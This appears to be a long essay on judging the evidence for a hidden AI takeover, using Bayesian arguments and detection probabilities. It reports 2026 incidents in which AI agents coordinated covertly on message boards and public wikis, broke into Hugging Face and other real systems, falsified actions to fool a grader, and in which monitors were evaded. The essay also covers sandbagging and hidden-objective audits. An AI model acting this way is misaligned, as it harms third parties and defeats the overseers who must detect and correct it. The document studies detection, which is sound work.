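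Observations do affect the comparison between a concealed takeover and a careless one. Take the figures above, with 99% for the ordinary world, 0.99% for a takeover that leaves traces and 0.01% for a perfectly concealed one. Suppose people search so thoroughly that they would certainly have found any traces, and they find none. That rules out the careless takeover. The ordinary world rises to about 99.99%, and the concealed takeover rises from 0.01% to 0.0101%, but the odds of a concealed takeover against the ordinary world are still 1 to 9,900. The total probability of a takeover has fallen from 1% to about 0.01%. The believer can now correctly say that any takeover still possible must be extremely well hidden, but that is no reason to believe that there is one.

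### Huemer's argument about the brain in a vat

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem. You might be a brain in a vat, with scientists using a computer to give you the experiences of an ordinary life. The sceptic argues that you have no good reason to reject this scenario, because it predicts exactly the experiences you have, and evidence can't count against a hypothesis that predicts it. Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, replies that the scenario hardly predicts your experiences at all, because it is compatible with nearly any other experiences too.

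Huemer wrote a computer program that gave a random colour to each point in a picture 1,000 points wide and 1,000 tall. He generated 200 pictures, and all of them looked like the static on an untuned television. Almost every possible arrangement of colours looks like that, and almost every sequence of experiences would be just as meaningless. If all we know is that a machine can give a brain any experience, we should expect the brain's experiences to be meaningless too.

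The scientists would presumably choose the brain's experiences rather than leave them to chance, so Huemer also considers what they might want. They might want the brain to feel pleasure, see purple, or live in a funny or beautiful simulation. Few of their possible purposes would lead them to simulate a rather bland life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays and their software without visible bugs, which Huemer considers difficult because he can't write a hundred lines of code without a bug.

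Huemer agrees that the idea that you perceive a real world doesn't predict your exact experiences either, such as looking at a yellow tablecloth now. He relies only on broad features of experience, such as objects that last and the absence of glitches. These features are likely if you reliably perceive a world of lasting objects that obey natural laws. The vat scenario also requires such a world, to hold the vat and the scientists, but it gives no reason to expect the brain's experiences to resemble that world.

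The same argument applies to the bare claim that an AI secretly controls the world. Such an AI could cover farmland with data centres, end every war or start several new ones. We have no particular reason to expect it to let OpenAI fall behind its own revenue targets, or to let investigators discover that models had escaped from their test environments. We would expect this kind of muddle if people were in charge. Everyday life is therefore evidence against the bare claim, though it doesn't contradict it.

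Huemer compares the vat scenario to a philosopher who tells Isaac Newton that there is no need for gravity, because God may choose to move the planets along the paths that astronomers have observed. God could equally have chosen any other paths, or kept the planets on these until New Year's Day and then moved them differently. A hidden AI ruler could likewise stop hiding its rule tomorrow, and nothing in the claim makes it more likely to keep hiding than to stop.

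Huemer doesn't reject theories for being strange. Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the sun contradicted what everyone could see, but it explained why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it would have been less plausible if they didn't. Huemer calls such theories serious. The claim about unauthorized jobs on cluster C is serious in this sense, however odd it sounds, because it predicts particular entries in particular records.

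### Tailoring the claim to the evidence

The best objection to Huemer is that a believer can add whatever details the claim is missing. The economist Bryan Caplan raised it in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 2*, an online discussion of a later book by Huemer. He asked why we couldn't compare the real world with a more specific rival, a simulation modelled on the real world. He admitted that this sounded ad hoc, but noted that engineers are already trying to simulate the real world in virtual reality. This more specific hypothesis predicts an ordinary-looking life as well as the real-world hypothesis does.

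In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer answered that the addition raises the probability of the evidence but lowers the prior by the same ratio or more, so the expanded claim ends up no more probable than the original. The table below shows this calculation for a hidden AI, assuming that one takeover in a hundred would leave the world looking ordinary.

| | An AI secretly controls the world | An AI secretly controls the world and keeps it looking ordinary |
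|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of an ordinary-looking world if the claim is true | 1% | 100% |
| The two multiplied | 0.01% | 0.01% |

We use the last row to compare either claim with the ordinary world, and it is the same for both claims. Someone who adds the stipulation but keeps the prior at 1% has made an arithmetic mistake.

In his rejoinder, *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Caplan accepted that the specific rival must have a lower prior, but asked why that prior should be low, since simulating reality is the main purpose of brains in vats in fiction. He thought the whole argument depended on giving the real world a high prior. Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that films like *The Matrix* use perfect simulations because they make a good story, and that only a tiny range of the scientists' possible motives and abilities would lead to such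 a simulation.

Caplan's question is harder to answer for a hidden AI than for a brain in a vat. The scientists have no obvious reason to simulate an ordinary life, but an AI that has seized power might well want everything to look normal so that nobody tries to take the power back. One in a hundred could therefore be much too low. But the AI must be able to hide everything, and Huemer's point about programs without bugs applies to it too. It must also use its power for something, such as getting more computing or different laws, and that will probably change the world in ways somebody could notice.

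Nobody can calculate the right figure. Huemer relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives each possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them, and the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In his example, a journey of 100 miles took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, there is a 1/2 chance that it took less than an hour and a half. If all speeds are equally probable, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed explains the duration. With a hidden AI, we could count the things it might do or the motives it might have, and there is less agreement about how to list either. So Huemer's argument establishes that a believer can't make the full-concealment claim fit the evidence better without lowering its prior probability, but not that this probability is 1 in 10,000 or any other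 number.

### Expected evidence must balance

Some believers go further and treat the lack of traces as positive support. In February 1942, two and a half months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage in his state was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (Warren, 1942, *California Attorney General Earl Warren*). He thought a fifth column, a group of secret enemy supporters, was waiting for the right date. The US government went on to intern Japanese Americans.

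Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences) uses likelihoods to explain Warren's mistake in treating the absence of sabotage in California as evidence of a fifth column. The absence of sabotage was more probable if there was no fifth column, even though a fifth column might hold back for a while, so it was evidence against one. At most, it could favour a patient fifth column over an impatient one, much as finding no signs of an AI takeover favours a careful AI over a careless one.

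In a companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, he gives the general rule. Let H be the claim and E some observation that we might make. Then:

P(H) = P(H, given E) × P(E) + P(H, given not E) × P(not E)

The prior is thus an average of the probabilities we would hold after seeing E and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would raise our confidence, the other must lower it. In the power-surge example, there was about a 10% chance of a surge, which would have raised the probability by about 1.9 percentage points. There was about a 90% chance of no surge, which would have lowered it by about 0.2 points. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel out.

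Yudkowsky takes one example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. In prison, they counted both fear and calm against her. Someone who saw only one trial would hear half of this reasoning and might find it persuasive. Spee had seen enough trials to know that the judges would have reached the same conclusion whatever the woman did.

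Anyone who says that the lack of traces supports a hidden AI takeover must accept that a trace would count against one. If engineers found unauthorized jobs that copied a model to new machines every night, the believer would have to feel reassured. Hardly anyone would, so the lack of such jobs can't be a reason for alarm. The only consistent alternative is to say that neither outcome is evidence, which means holding the full-concealment claim while admitting that nothing supports it.

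The rule is sometimes hard to believe, because people who are right do tend to find evidence in their favour. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two rival hypotheses that start at 50% each. On average, the data will raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if the second is true. A person who doesn't yet know which is true should therefore expect the first to stay at 50% on average. Someone who confidently expects next year's news to make them more worried about a hidden takeover should already be more worried.

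### A search that finds nothing

If finding something would support a claim, then not finding it must count against the claim, at least a little. For this reason, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. He suggests reading it more charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is usually only weak evidence of absence. For example, intermediate fossils favour the theory that two species share an ancestor over the theory that they don't. Failing to find any favours separate ancestry, but only weakly, because few animals ever become fossils.

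How much a failed search counts depends on its *detection probability*, *d*, the chance that it would find the hidden activity if the activity existed. Suppose that the search never gives a false alarm. If the claim is true, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − *d*. If the claim is false, it is certain to find nothing. So, when a search finds nothing:

likelihood ratio = (1 − *d*) ÷ 1 = 1 − *d*

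A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If a search with a detection probability of 0.9 finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the odds become 0.1 to 99 and the probability falls to about 0.1%. If the detection probability is only 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls to about 0.9%. Both searchers can truthfully report that they found nothing, but the first has removed nine-tenths of the suspicion and the second only about a tenth. For a perfectly concealed AI, the detection probability *d* is 0, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

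Most real searches give false alarms. If *f* is the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, the ratio is (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*) for a search that finds nothing and *d* ÷ *f* for a search that raises an alarm. With *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, a clean result lowers a 1% probability to about 0.13%, while an alarm raises it only to about 4.3%. An alarm from such a search is a good reason to look more closely, but it would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

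Sober also holds that people should describe what they saw as fully as they can. If engineers find no rogue agent but do find three crashed jobs and a gap in the logs, they need to include the crashes and the gap in the result, then ask how probable that whole result would be with a rogue agent and without one. The two probabilities will often be about equal.

The detection probability is usually the least well-supported number in the calculation. If nobody has tested the search on hidden activity of a known kind, *d* is a matter of opinion, and two people can draw very different conclusions from the same search that found nothing. Someone who thinks 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely values should average the two chances of missing the activity, 0.1 and 0.9. That gives a ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 1% prior to about 0.5%. Testing the search would then be more useful than arguing about the result,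 and the next section covers what such tests have found.

### Why ten searches may be little better than three

When searches are independent, meaning that one search's failure to find hidden activity that exists doesn't make another's failure more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. If the activity exists, three independent searches that each have a detection probability of 0.5 will all miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If all three find nothing, a prior of 1% falls to about 0.13%. Even poor searches can lower the probability substantially if there are enough of them. If ten independent searches, each with a detection probability of only 0.1, find nothing, the same prior falls to about 0.35%.

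Searches of the same kind are rarely independent, because they tend to share blind spots. Imagine ten teams that each examine the job records of the same cluster. There is a 20% chance that the agent, if it exists, can edit the records, and then no team will find it. If it can't edit them, each team has a 50% chance of finding it. A single team will miss the agent with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is 0.6. Someone who knew only this figure might multiply it by itself for each further team:

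| Number of teams that find nothing | Chance that all miss the agent, if wrongly treated as independent | Actual chance that all miss it | What is left of a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The chance that all the teams miss the agent never falls below 20%, however many teams there are. Treating ten teams as independent would lower the 1% to about 0.006%, which is more than thirty times too low.

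After ten clean reports, nearly all the remaining suspicion is about an agent that edits the records, so checking them an eleventh time would add almost nothing. A search that doesn't depend on the records would help much more. If checking the electricity meter has a 50% chance of exposing such an agent, a normal reading would lower the remaining 0.2% probability to about 0.1%. So the believer who said that the AI had deleted its log entries but couldn't reach the meter gave the engineers useful advice.

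### When the stakes are enormous

Someone may accept all of this as an account of what to believe and still object that belief isn't the point. Huemer himself grants that the brain-in-a-vat scenario has some probability above zero, but dismisses this: "Practically everything has a nonzero probability all the time, and who cares?" Someone thinking about the end of humanity might care a good deal. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden AI will eventually kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. Governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller disasters, and homeowners insure their houses without evidence that they are about to burn down.

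This objection is right that a low probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a danger. Ignoring every possibility below some probability threshold doesn't help much, because one can divide almost any serious danger into many possibilities that each fall below it.

An expected loss justifies an action only if the action would reduce it, and a claim that fits every observation gives us no way to tell which actions would. Suppose someone proposes shutting down every large data centre. If a hostile AI secretly rules the world, this might save everyone, though an AI with that much control would probably prevent it. But the hidden AI might be the only thing holding back a more dangerous one, in which case the shutdown would remove that protection. No observation favours either story. If they are equally probable and the stakes are equal, the possible benefit and the possible harm cancel, leaving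 only the losses that the shutdown is certain to cause.

Such stories may not cancel exactly. One could reasonably think that an AI which seizes power in secret is more likely to be hostile than protective. If the hostile story has a probability of 2 in 10,000 and the protective one has 1 in 10,000, the shutdown saves a net 800,000 expected lives, assuming that it would work. If the probabilities are reversed, it loses as many. The decision then depends entirely on the difference between two tiny priors that no observation can correct. In a related problem that philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. A person who always pays can be made to do anything by whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

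House insurance avoids this problem because insurers have records of how often houses burn down, and everyone knows that a fire policy pays out only after a fire. Nobody has either kind of knowledge about a perfectly hidden AI, and people who acted against one would never find out whether they had succeeded.

Spending on detection can expose a hidden AI takeover only if the concealment is imperfect. Job records that no AI can edit and meters that aren't connected to any network would make many imperfectly hidden takeovers easier to detect. The case for paying for them doesn't depend on the claim of full concealment. If the start of such a takeover has a prior probability of 1%, a search with a 90% chance of detecting it when it happens has a 0.9% chance of exposing one, perhaps while people can still stop it. That could easily be worth the money.

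## How to look for a hidden takeover

The more likely a search is to detect a hidden takeover, the more it should reassure us when it finds nothing. That likelihood depends on what traces the hidden activity leaves and who can see them. An AI gaining control of decisions or resources on a large scale would have to run on computers, use electricity, communicate, and probably pay for things. All of this leaves traces, but most of them also have innocent explanations.

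### What a hidden AI would need

| What the AI needs | Trace it leaves | Who could see the trace | Innocent explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Jobs nobody requested, unknown user accounts, overloaded services | Engineers who run the cluster, companies that rent out machines | An employee's unapproved job, faulty software |
| Electricity | More power use than the recorded jobs need | The data centre's operator, the power company | Extra cooling in hot weather, a faulty meter |
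| Money | Payments, attempted payments, new accounts | Banks, payment companies, suppliers | Ordinary fraud, a badly recorded expense |
| Network access | Connections in logs, messages and files on other people's websites | Network staff, website owners, sometimes anyone | Search-engine crawlers, spam, human hackers |
| People who act for it | Messages, contracts, payments, testimony | The people themselves, their employers and banks | A person who uses an AI, or pretends to be one |

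Job records are the obvious place to start, but comparing them with the list of requests, as company D's engineers did for cluster C, would have missed most of what OpenAI's agents did when they went astray in 2026. OpenAI itself had launched those agents as part of training runs and tests, so most of their computing belonged to approved jobs.

Monitoring electricity use is mainly useful for finding large operations. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly ten kilowatts, which nobody would notice in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. A thousand such servers would add a tenth to the centre's consumption. But this method can detect only extra consumption, and agents inside an approved job use power that the operator already expects to supply.

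According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money during a 2026 test to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It failed, then found an email provider it could use without paying. An AI that needed a thousand servers could hardly get them without money, unless it stole the computing time. But payment companies see so much fraud that they might have no reason to suspect an AI was behind another attempt.

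Network traces are often the easiest for outsiders to find, because some end up on public pages. Human helpers would leave messages and payment records, and they could also change their minds and tell someone. In the largest incident of 2026, the agents recruited other agents instead of people, and the recruiters' messages survived.

Hiding a takeover creates more traces, because a falsified record may disagree with one that the AI hasn't touched. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of OpenAI agents' reasoning and actions. In at least 96 of them, the agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. These falsifications were small, obvious experiments meant to fool an automatic marking program, not people. The investigators looked for subtler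 falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

### Three discoveries in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, and the staff who responded found that agents taking a test of hacking skills were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, but by 8 July agents had started a new board.

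The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, credits the detection to an automated system that looks for anomalies in security data. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.

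On 19 July an alert about unusual use of internal credentials led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already been investigating the same break-in. It had replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up and had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their investigation had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators spent six days at the company. They had far too much material to read themselves,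 so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they admit that it could have misled them without their noticing.

**DseWiki** is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. Agents first edited it on 24 May, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). A moderator noticed on 2 June and began cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, mostly to share answers to timed research tasks. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July.

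The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the edits in late August. Its members had been looking for other agents on the internet since the Hugging Face attack. With help from an AI model, they listed the kinds of website where an agent might be able to leave text, and then checked examples. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September, the day the group published its report.

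The researchers recognized AI agents by their speed and their intense focus on technical questions. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs pointed to Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. None of this was conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name and Microsoft has many customers. The logs also recorded visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. According to Common Dreams, the report takes these visits as a sign that the company knew about the activity by 21 June and shut the agents down.

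OpenAI disputes parts of this account. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that attempts to widen the company's internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation. OpenAI also rejected an outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, and said the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in that report.

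Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement OpenAI made the day after the story appeared. In it, OpenAI refers to "our agents", so it accepts that the agents were its own. OpenAI says that it considered the wiki incident similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such cases. It does not say when it found out about the incident. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived.

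OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review started on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in a closed environment, but someone had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

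In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found some transcripts the review had missed and identified a fourth intrusion, from January. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic also revised its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had said it believed, since the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

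| | Hugging Face | DseWiki | Anthropic's intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 May (first note between agents); 10 July (first use of stolen credentials) | 11 May (first attempts on wikis); 24 May (first edits on DseWiki) | January (one case); April or later (three cases) |
| First notice inside the company | Late May (messages); 20 July (link to the break-in) | OpenAI's statement gives no date; outsiders infer 21 June | 24 July (three cases); August (one case) |
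| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September | 30 July (three cases); 9 September (one case) |
| Full account | 26 August | 4 September, by outsiders | 9 September; only a preliminary assessment of the January case |
| Who found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The Nightingale Collective | Anthropic |
| From what trace | Anomalies in security data; unusual use of credentials | Public edits, account names, server logs | Transcripts of test runs |

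These incidents give some idea of how long unauthorized AI activity can go on before anyone understands it. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the main break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. None of the incidents was a takeover, because people could still stop the agents.

### Seeing a trace without recognizing it

One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, and the on-call staff saw it in June, but neither grasped what it meant. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July were unaware of its significance. So press accounts are only partly right that OpenAI's agents ran loose for two months without anyone realizing.

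People outside the company also saw the traces and settled on ordinary explanations. DseWiki's moderator saw thousands of strange edits and cleaned them up as spam. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, the library's security system removed it after about an hour, but nobody at the library seems to have known that an AI had published it.

The detection probability is therefore the chance that someone sees a trace multiplied by the chance that they recognize it. If a company's staff would see 80% of hidden activity but recognize only a quarter of what they saw, their detection probability would be 20%. More sensors would raise that to 25% at most. Better training for the people who answer the alarms, or a rule about when to stop a test, could raise it much more. OpenAI has since said that it will define which kinds of behaviour staff must report to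 someone more senior.

A large cluster raises too many alarms for its staff to investigate each one as a possible takeover. It takes less work to ask what would be different if the innocent explanation were true. If spammers had written the DseWiki pages, for instance, the pages would probably have advertised something, but they were full of answers to questions about American wages.

### The cases that nobody has found

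The cases above all involve hidden activity that somebody eventually discovered. Perfectly hidden activity could not have appeared in the table, and very well-hidden activity probably would not have. Statisticians call this a *selection* problem, because the way we found the cases also determined which kinds we found.

The known agents were not especially careful. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence. The agents on DseWiki discussed how to avoid detection, but on pages that anyone could read. We can't conclude from these agents that an AI determined to stay hidden would be as easy to find.

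Selection also distorts the delays we see between an escape and its discovery. Suppose twenty escapes happened in May, and ten are discovered within two months and the other ten after two years. In September we would know of only the first ten, and we would conclude that escapes come to light within two months. Such an impression can change quickly. Until the January case at Anthropic came to light in August, the company's earliest known intrusion dated from April.

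After the DseWiki report, other investigators quickly found more sites that the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six sets of investigators. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 further sites, and the Nightingale Collective had counted 23. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, mentions a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents had requested one address tens of thousands of times.

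#### Estimating the total from an overlap

When two people search independently, you can use the overlap between what they find to estimate how much they both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 20 websites that agents have used and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team B found 10 of A's 20 sites, so it seems to find about half of what exists. If its 15 sites are half of the total, there are 30. In general:

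estimated total = (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found

The teams have found 25 different sites between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered. The estimated total would be higher if their lists overlapped less. If only 3 sites were on both lists, it would be 100.

The method assumes that a site on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's. This assumption fails when some sites are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 sites, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any one of 40 easy sites and a 5% chance of finding any one of 60 obscure ones. Each team will find about 23 sites, and about 10 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a little over 50, about half the true number. If the obscure sites were impossible to find, the estimate would include only the easy ones.

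Teams can also make the estimate too high by dividing up the work. If A searches only German sites and B only American ones, their finds won't overlap and the formula will give no finite answer, even if the teams have found everything.

The six sets of investigators in September were far from independent. Many started from text or user names on DseWiki and looked for the same strings elsewhere, so all of them would have missed agents that had written something quite different. Most of the investigators reported the same core group of sites. Applying the formula to their lists would probably give too low an estimate, and the estimate would not cover agents that had never written on a public page.

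Wijk and colleagues used similar reasoning to check whether their transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But OpenAI had assembled most of the collection by searching for transcripts that mentioned the board, so an agent that had never used the board could be missing from both the board and the collection.

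Anthropic had a similar opportunity after finding the January case. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four only one time in sixteen, so the actual chance is probably higher for incidents like these. However, Anthropic designed the search after studying the four cases, which may have made them unusually easy to find again. The search also covered only Anthropic's own records, and the company's count leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

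### Searches where someone knows the answer

The best way to measure a detection probability is to hide something on purpose and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they hid an objective inside a language model. They did not test whether people could find a model loose on a network, but the measurement works in the same way.

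Developers often train a model with a *reward model*, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in such programs. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suits the dish. They trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

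Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer might, and did not find the objective.

All three teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true detection probability could easily be much lower than 100%. Even if it were only 37%, all three would succeed about one time in twenty. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Because all the teams examined the same altered model, the experiment couldn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm about a normal one.

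Later tests have been less encouraging. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same task to an AI investigator. Working alone, it found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team a mix of normal models and models that were deliberately hiding their abilities, and the team could not reliably tell which were which.

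If someone gives a 10% prior to a model having a hidden objective and an investigation finds nothing, how far that probability should fall depends on the investigation's chance of detecting such an objective. With a 75% chance, the overall rate for the four human teams, it falls to about 2.7%. With the lone AI investigator's 13%, it falls only to about 8.8%. Companies increasingly leave this kind of work to AI systems because there is too much for people to read, so the 13% rate may often be more relevant.

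### How long secrets last

A common argument against any large hidden plot is that somebody would have talked. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, put numbers on this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He supposed that each of *N* people who share a secret has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which he called φ. He then gave the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years as:

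L = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. About 411,000 people worked for NASA at the height of the moon programme. If all of them had known that the landings were fake, the formula gives a 95% chance that the secret would have come out in under four years. To have at least a 95% chance of keeping a secret for five years, a group could have no more than about 2,500 members.

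Critics point out that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out, which is the selection problem again. If many secrets never come out, the average *p* is lower than he thought and secrets last longer. His headcounts are also doubtful, since he counted about 30,000 people for the surveillance programme, roughly the agency's whole staff, and many of them may have known nothing about it.

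The formula also has problems. φ can never exceed 1, so it allows at most one leak a year on average, however many people know. For the moon landings, multiplying *N* by *p* instead gives about 1.7 leaks a year, and the time until a 95% chance of exposure falls from 3.7 years to about 1.8. As people who know the secret die, the formula can also give a falling probability that the secret has already come out, which is impossible.

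Even a better formula wouldn't apply well to copies of one AI. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of talking in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A thousand copies of the same model have similar dispositions, so if one would keep quiet, most of the others probably would too. If they all decided alike, the chance that any of them would talk would be only 0.1%. Real copies are somewhere in between, because they have different tasks and see different things. But Wijk and colleagues found that at the height of the Hugging Face attack, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, even though agents recognized that the attack was unethical.

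Copies of an AI leave evidence of a kind that human plotters seldom do. Much of their thinking is recorded as written reasoning, and they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Adding copies may not make it more likely that one will object to a plot, but it does create more text that someone could find.

Grimes's model applies better to the people around the AI. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials kept the DseWiki episode quiet for weeks, and some of the details came from people who spoke to its reporters anonymously. An AI whose takeover depended on many employees staying silent would face the same risk of leaks.

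### How well Anthropic's own checks work

The intrusions also let Anthropic judge its own checks, because it now knew of behaviour that they should have revealed. In its September assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution among the permitted targets. The tests evidently had a low probability of detecting this kind of behaviour, so finding little should not have reassured anyone much.

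Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three intrusions it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Other new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated and harmless. Anthropic already knew about the behaviour in these tests, so even the good results may overstate how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

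Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack a computer system. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four intrusions, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions. OpenAI allowed its investigators only six days and a narrow range of dates.

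## How to word an AI forecast so that it can be settled

Even a forecast with a number and a date can end in an argument, because people who agree about what happened may disagree about what the words meant. Forecasters try to prevent this by writing *resolution criteria* in advance, which specify the rule, source and date for declaring the forecast right or wrong. A complete forecast has six parts, which Cotra's revenue forecast can illustrate.

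| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as a yearly rate | Nobody knows what to measure, as with Cotra's remark about being more than halfway to takeover |
| Threshold | Above $110 billion | "Revenue will soar" fits growth of 50% and growth of 500% |
| Date | December 2026 | The forecast can never fail, because the event may still come |
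| Source | Company accounts, or a named substitute if there are none | Each side picks the figure it likes: Anthropic's autumn revenue was $81 billion or $68 billion a year, depending on the method |
| Probability | 50% | "May" and "could" fit either outcome |
| Decider | A named person with no stake in the result | Forecasters mark their own work |

A forecaster can test the wording by showing it to someone who disagrees with the forecast and asking which outcomes would make the forecast correct. If that person's list differs from the forecaster's, the wording needs more work.

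### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that after twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that a programmer would still have to decide what the program was for and how to design it.

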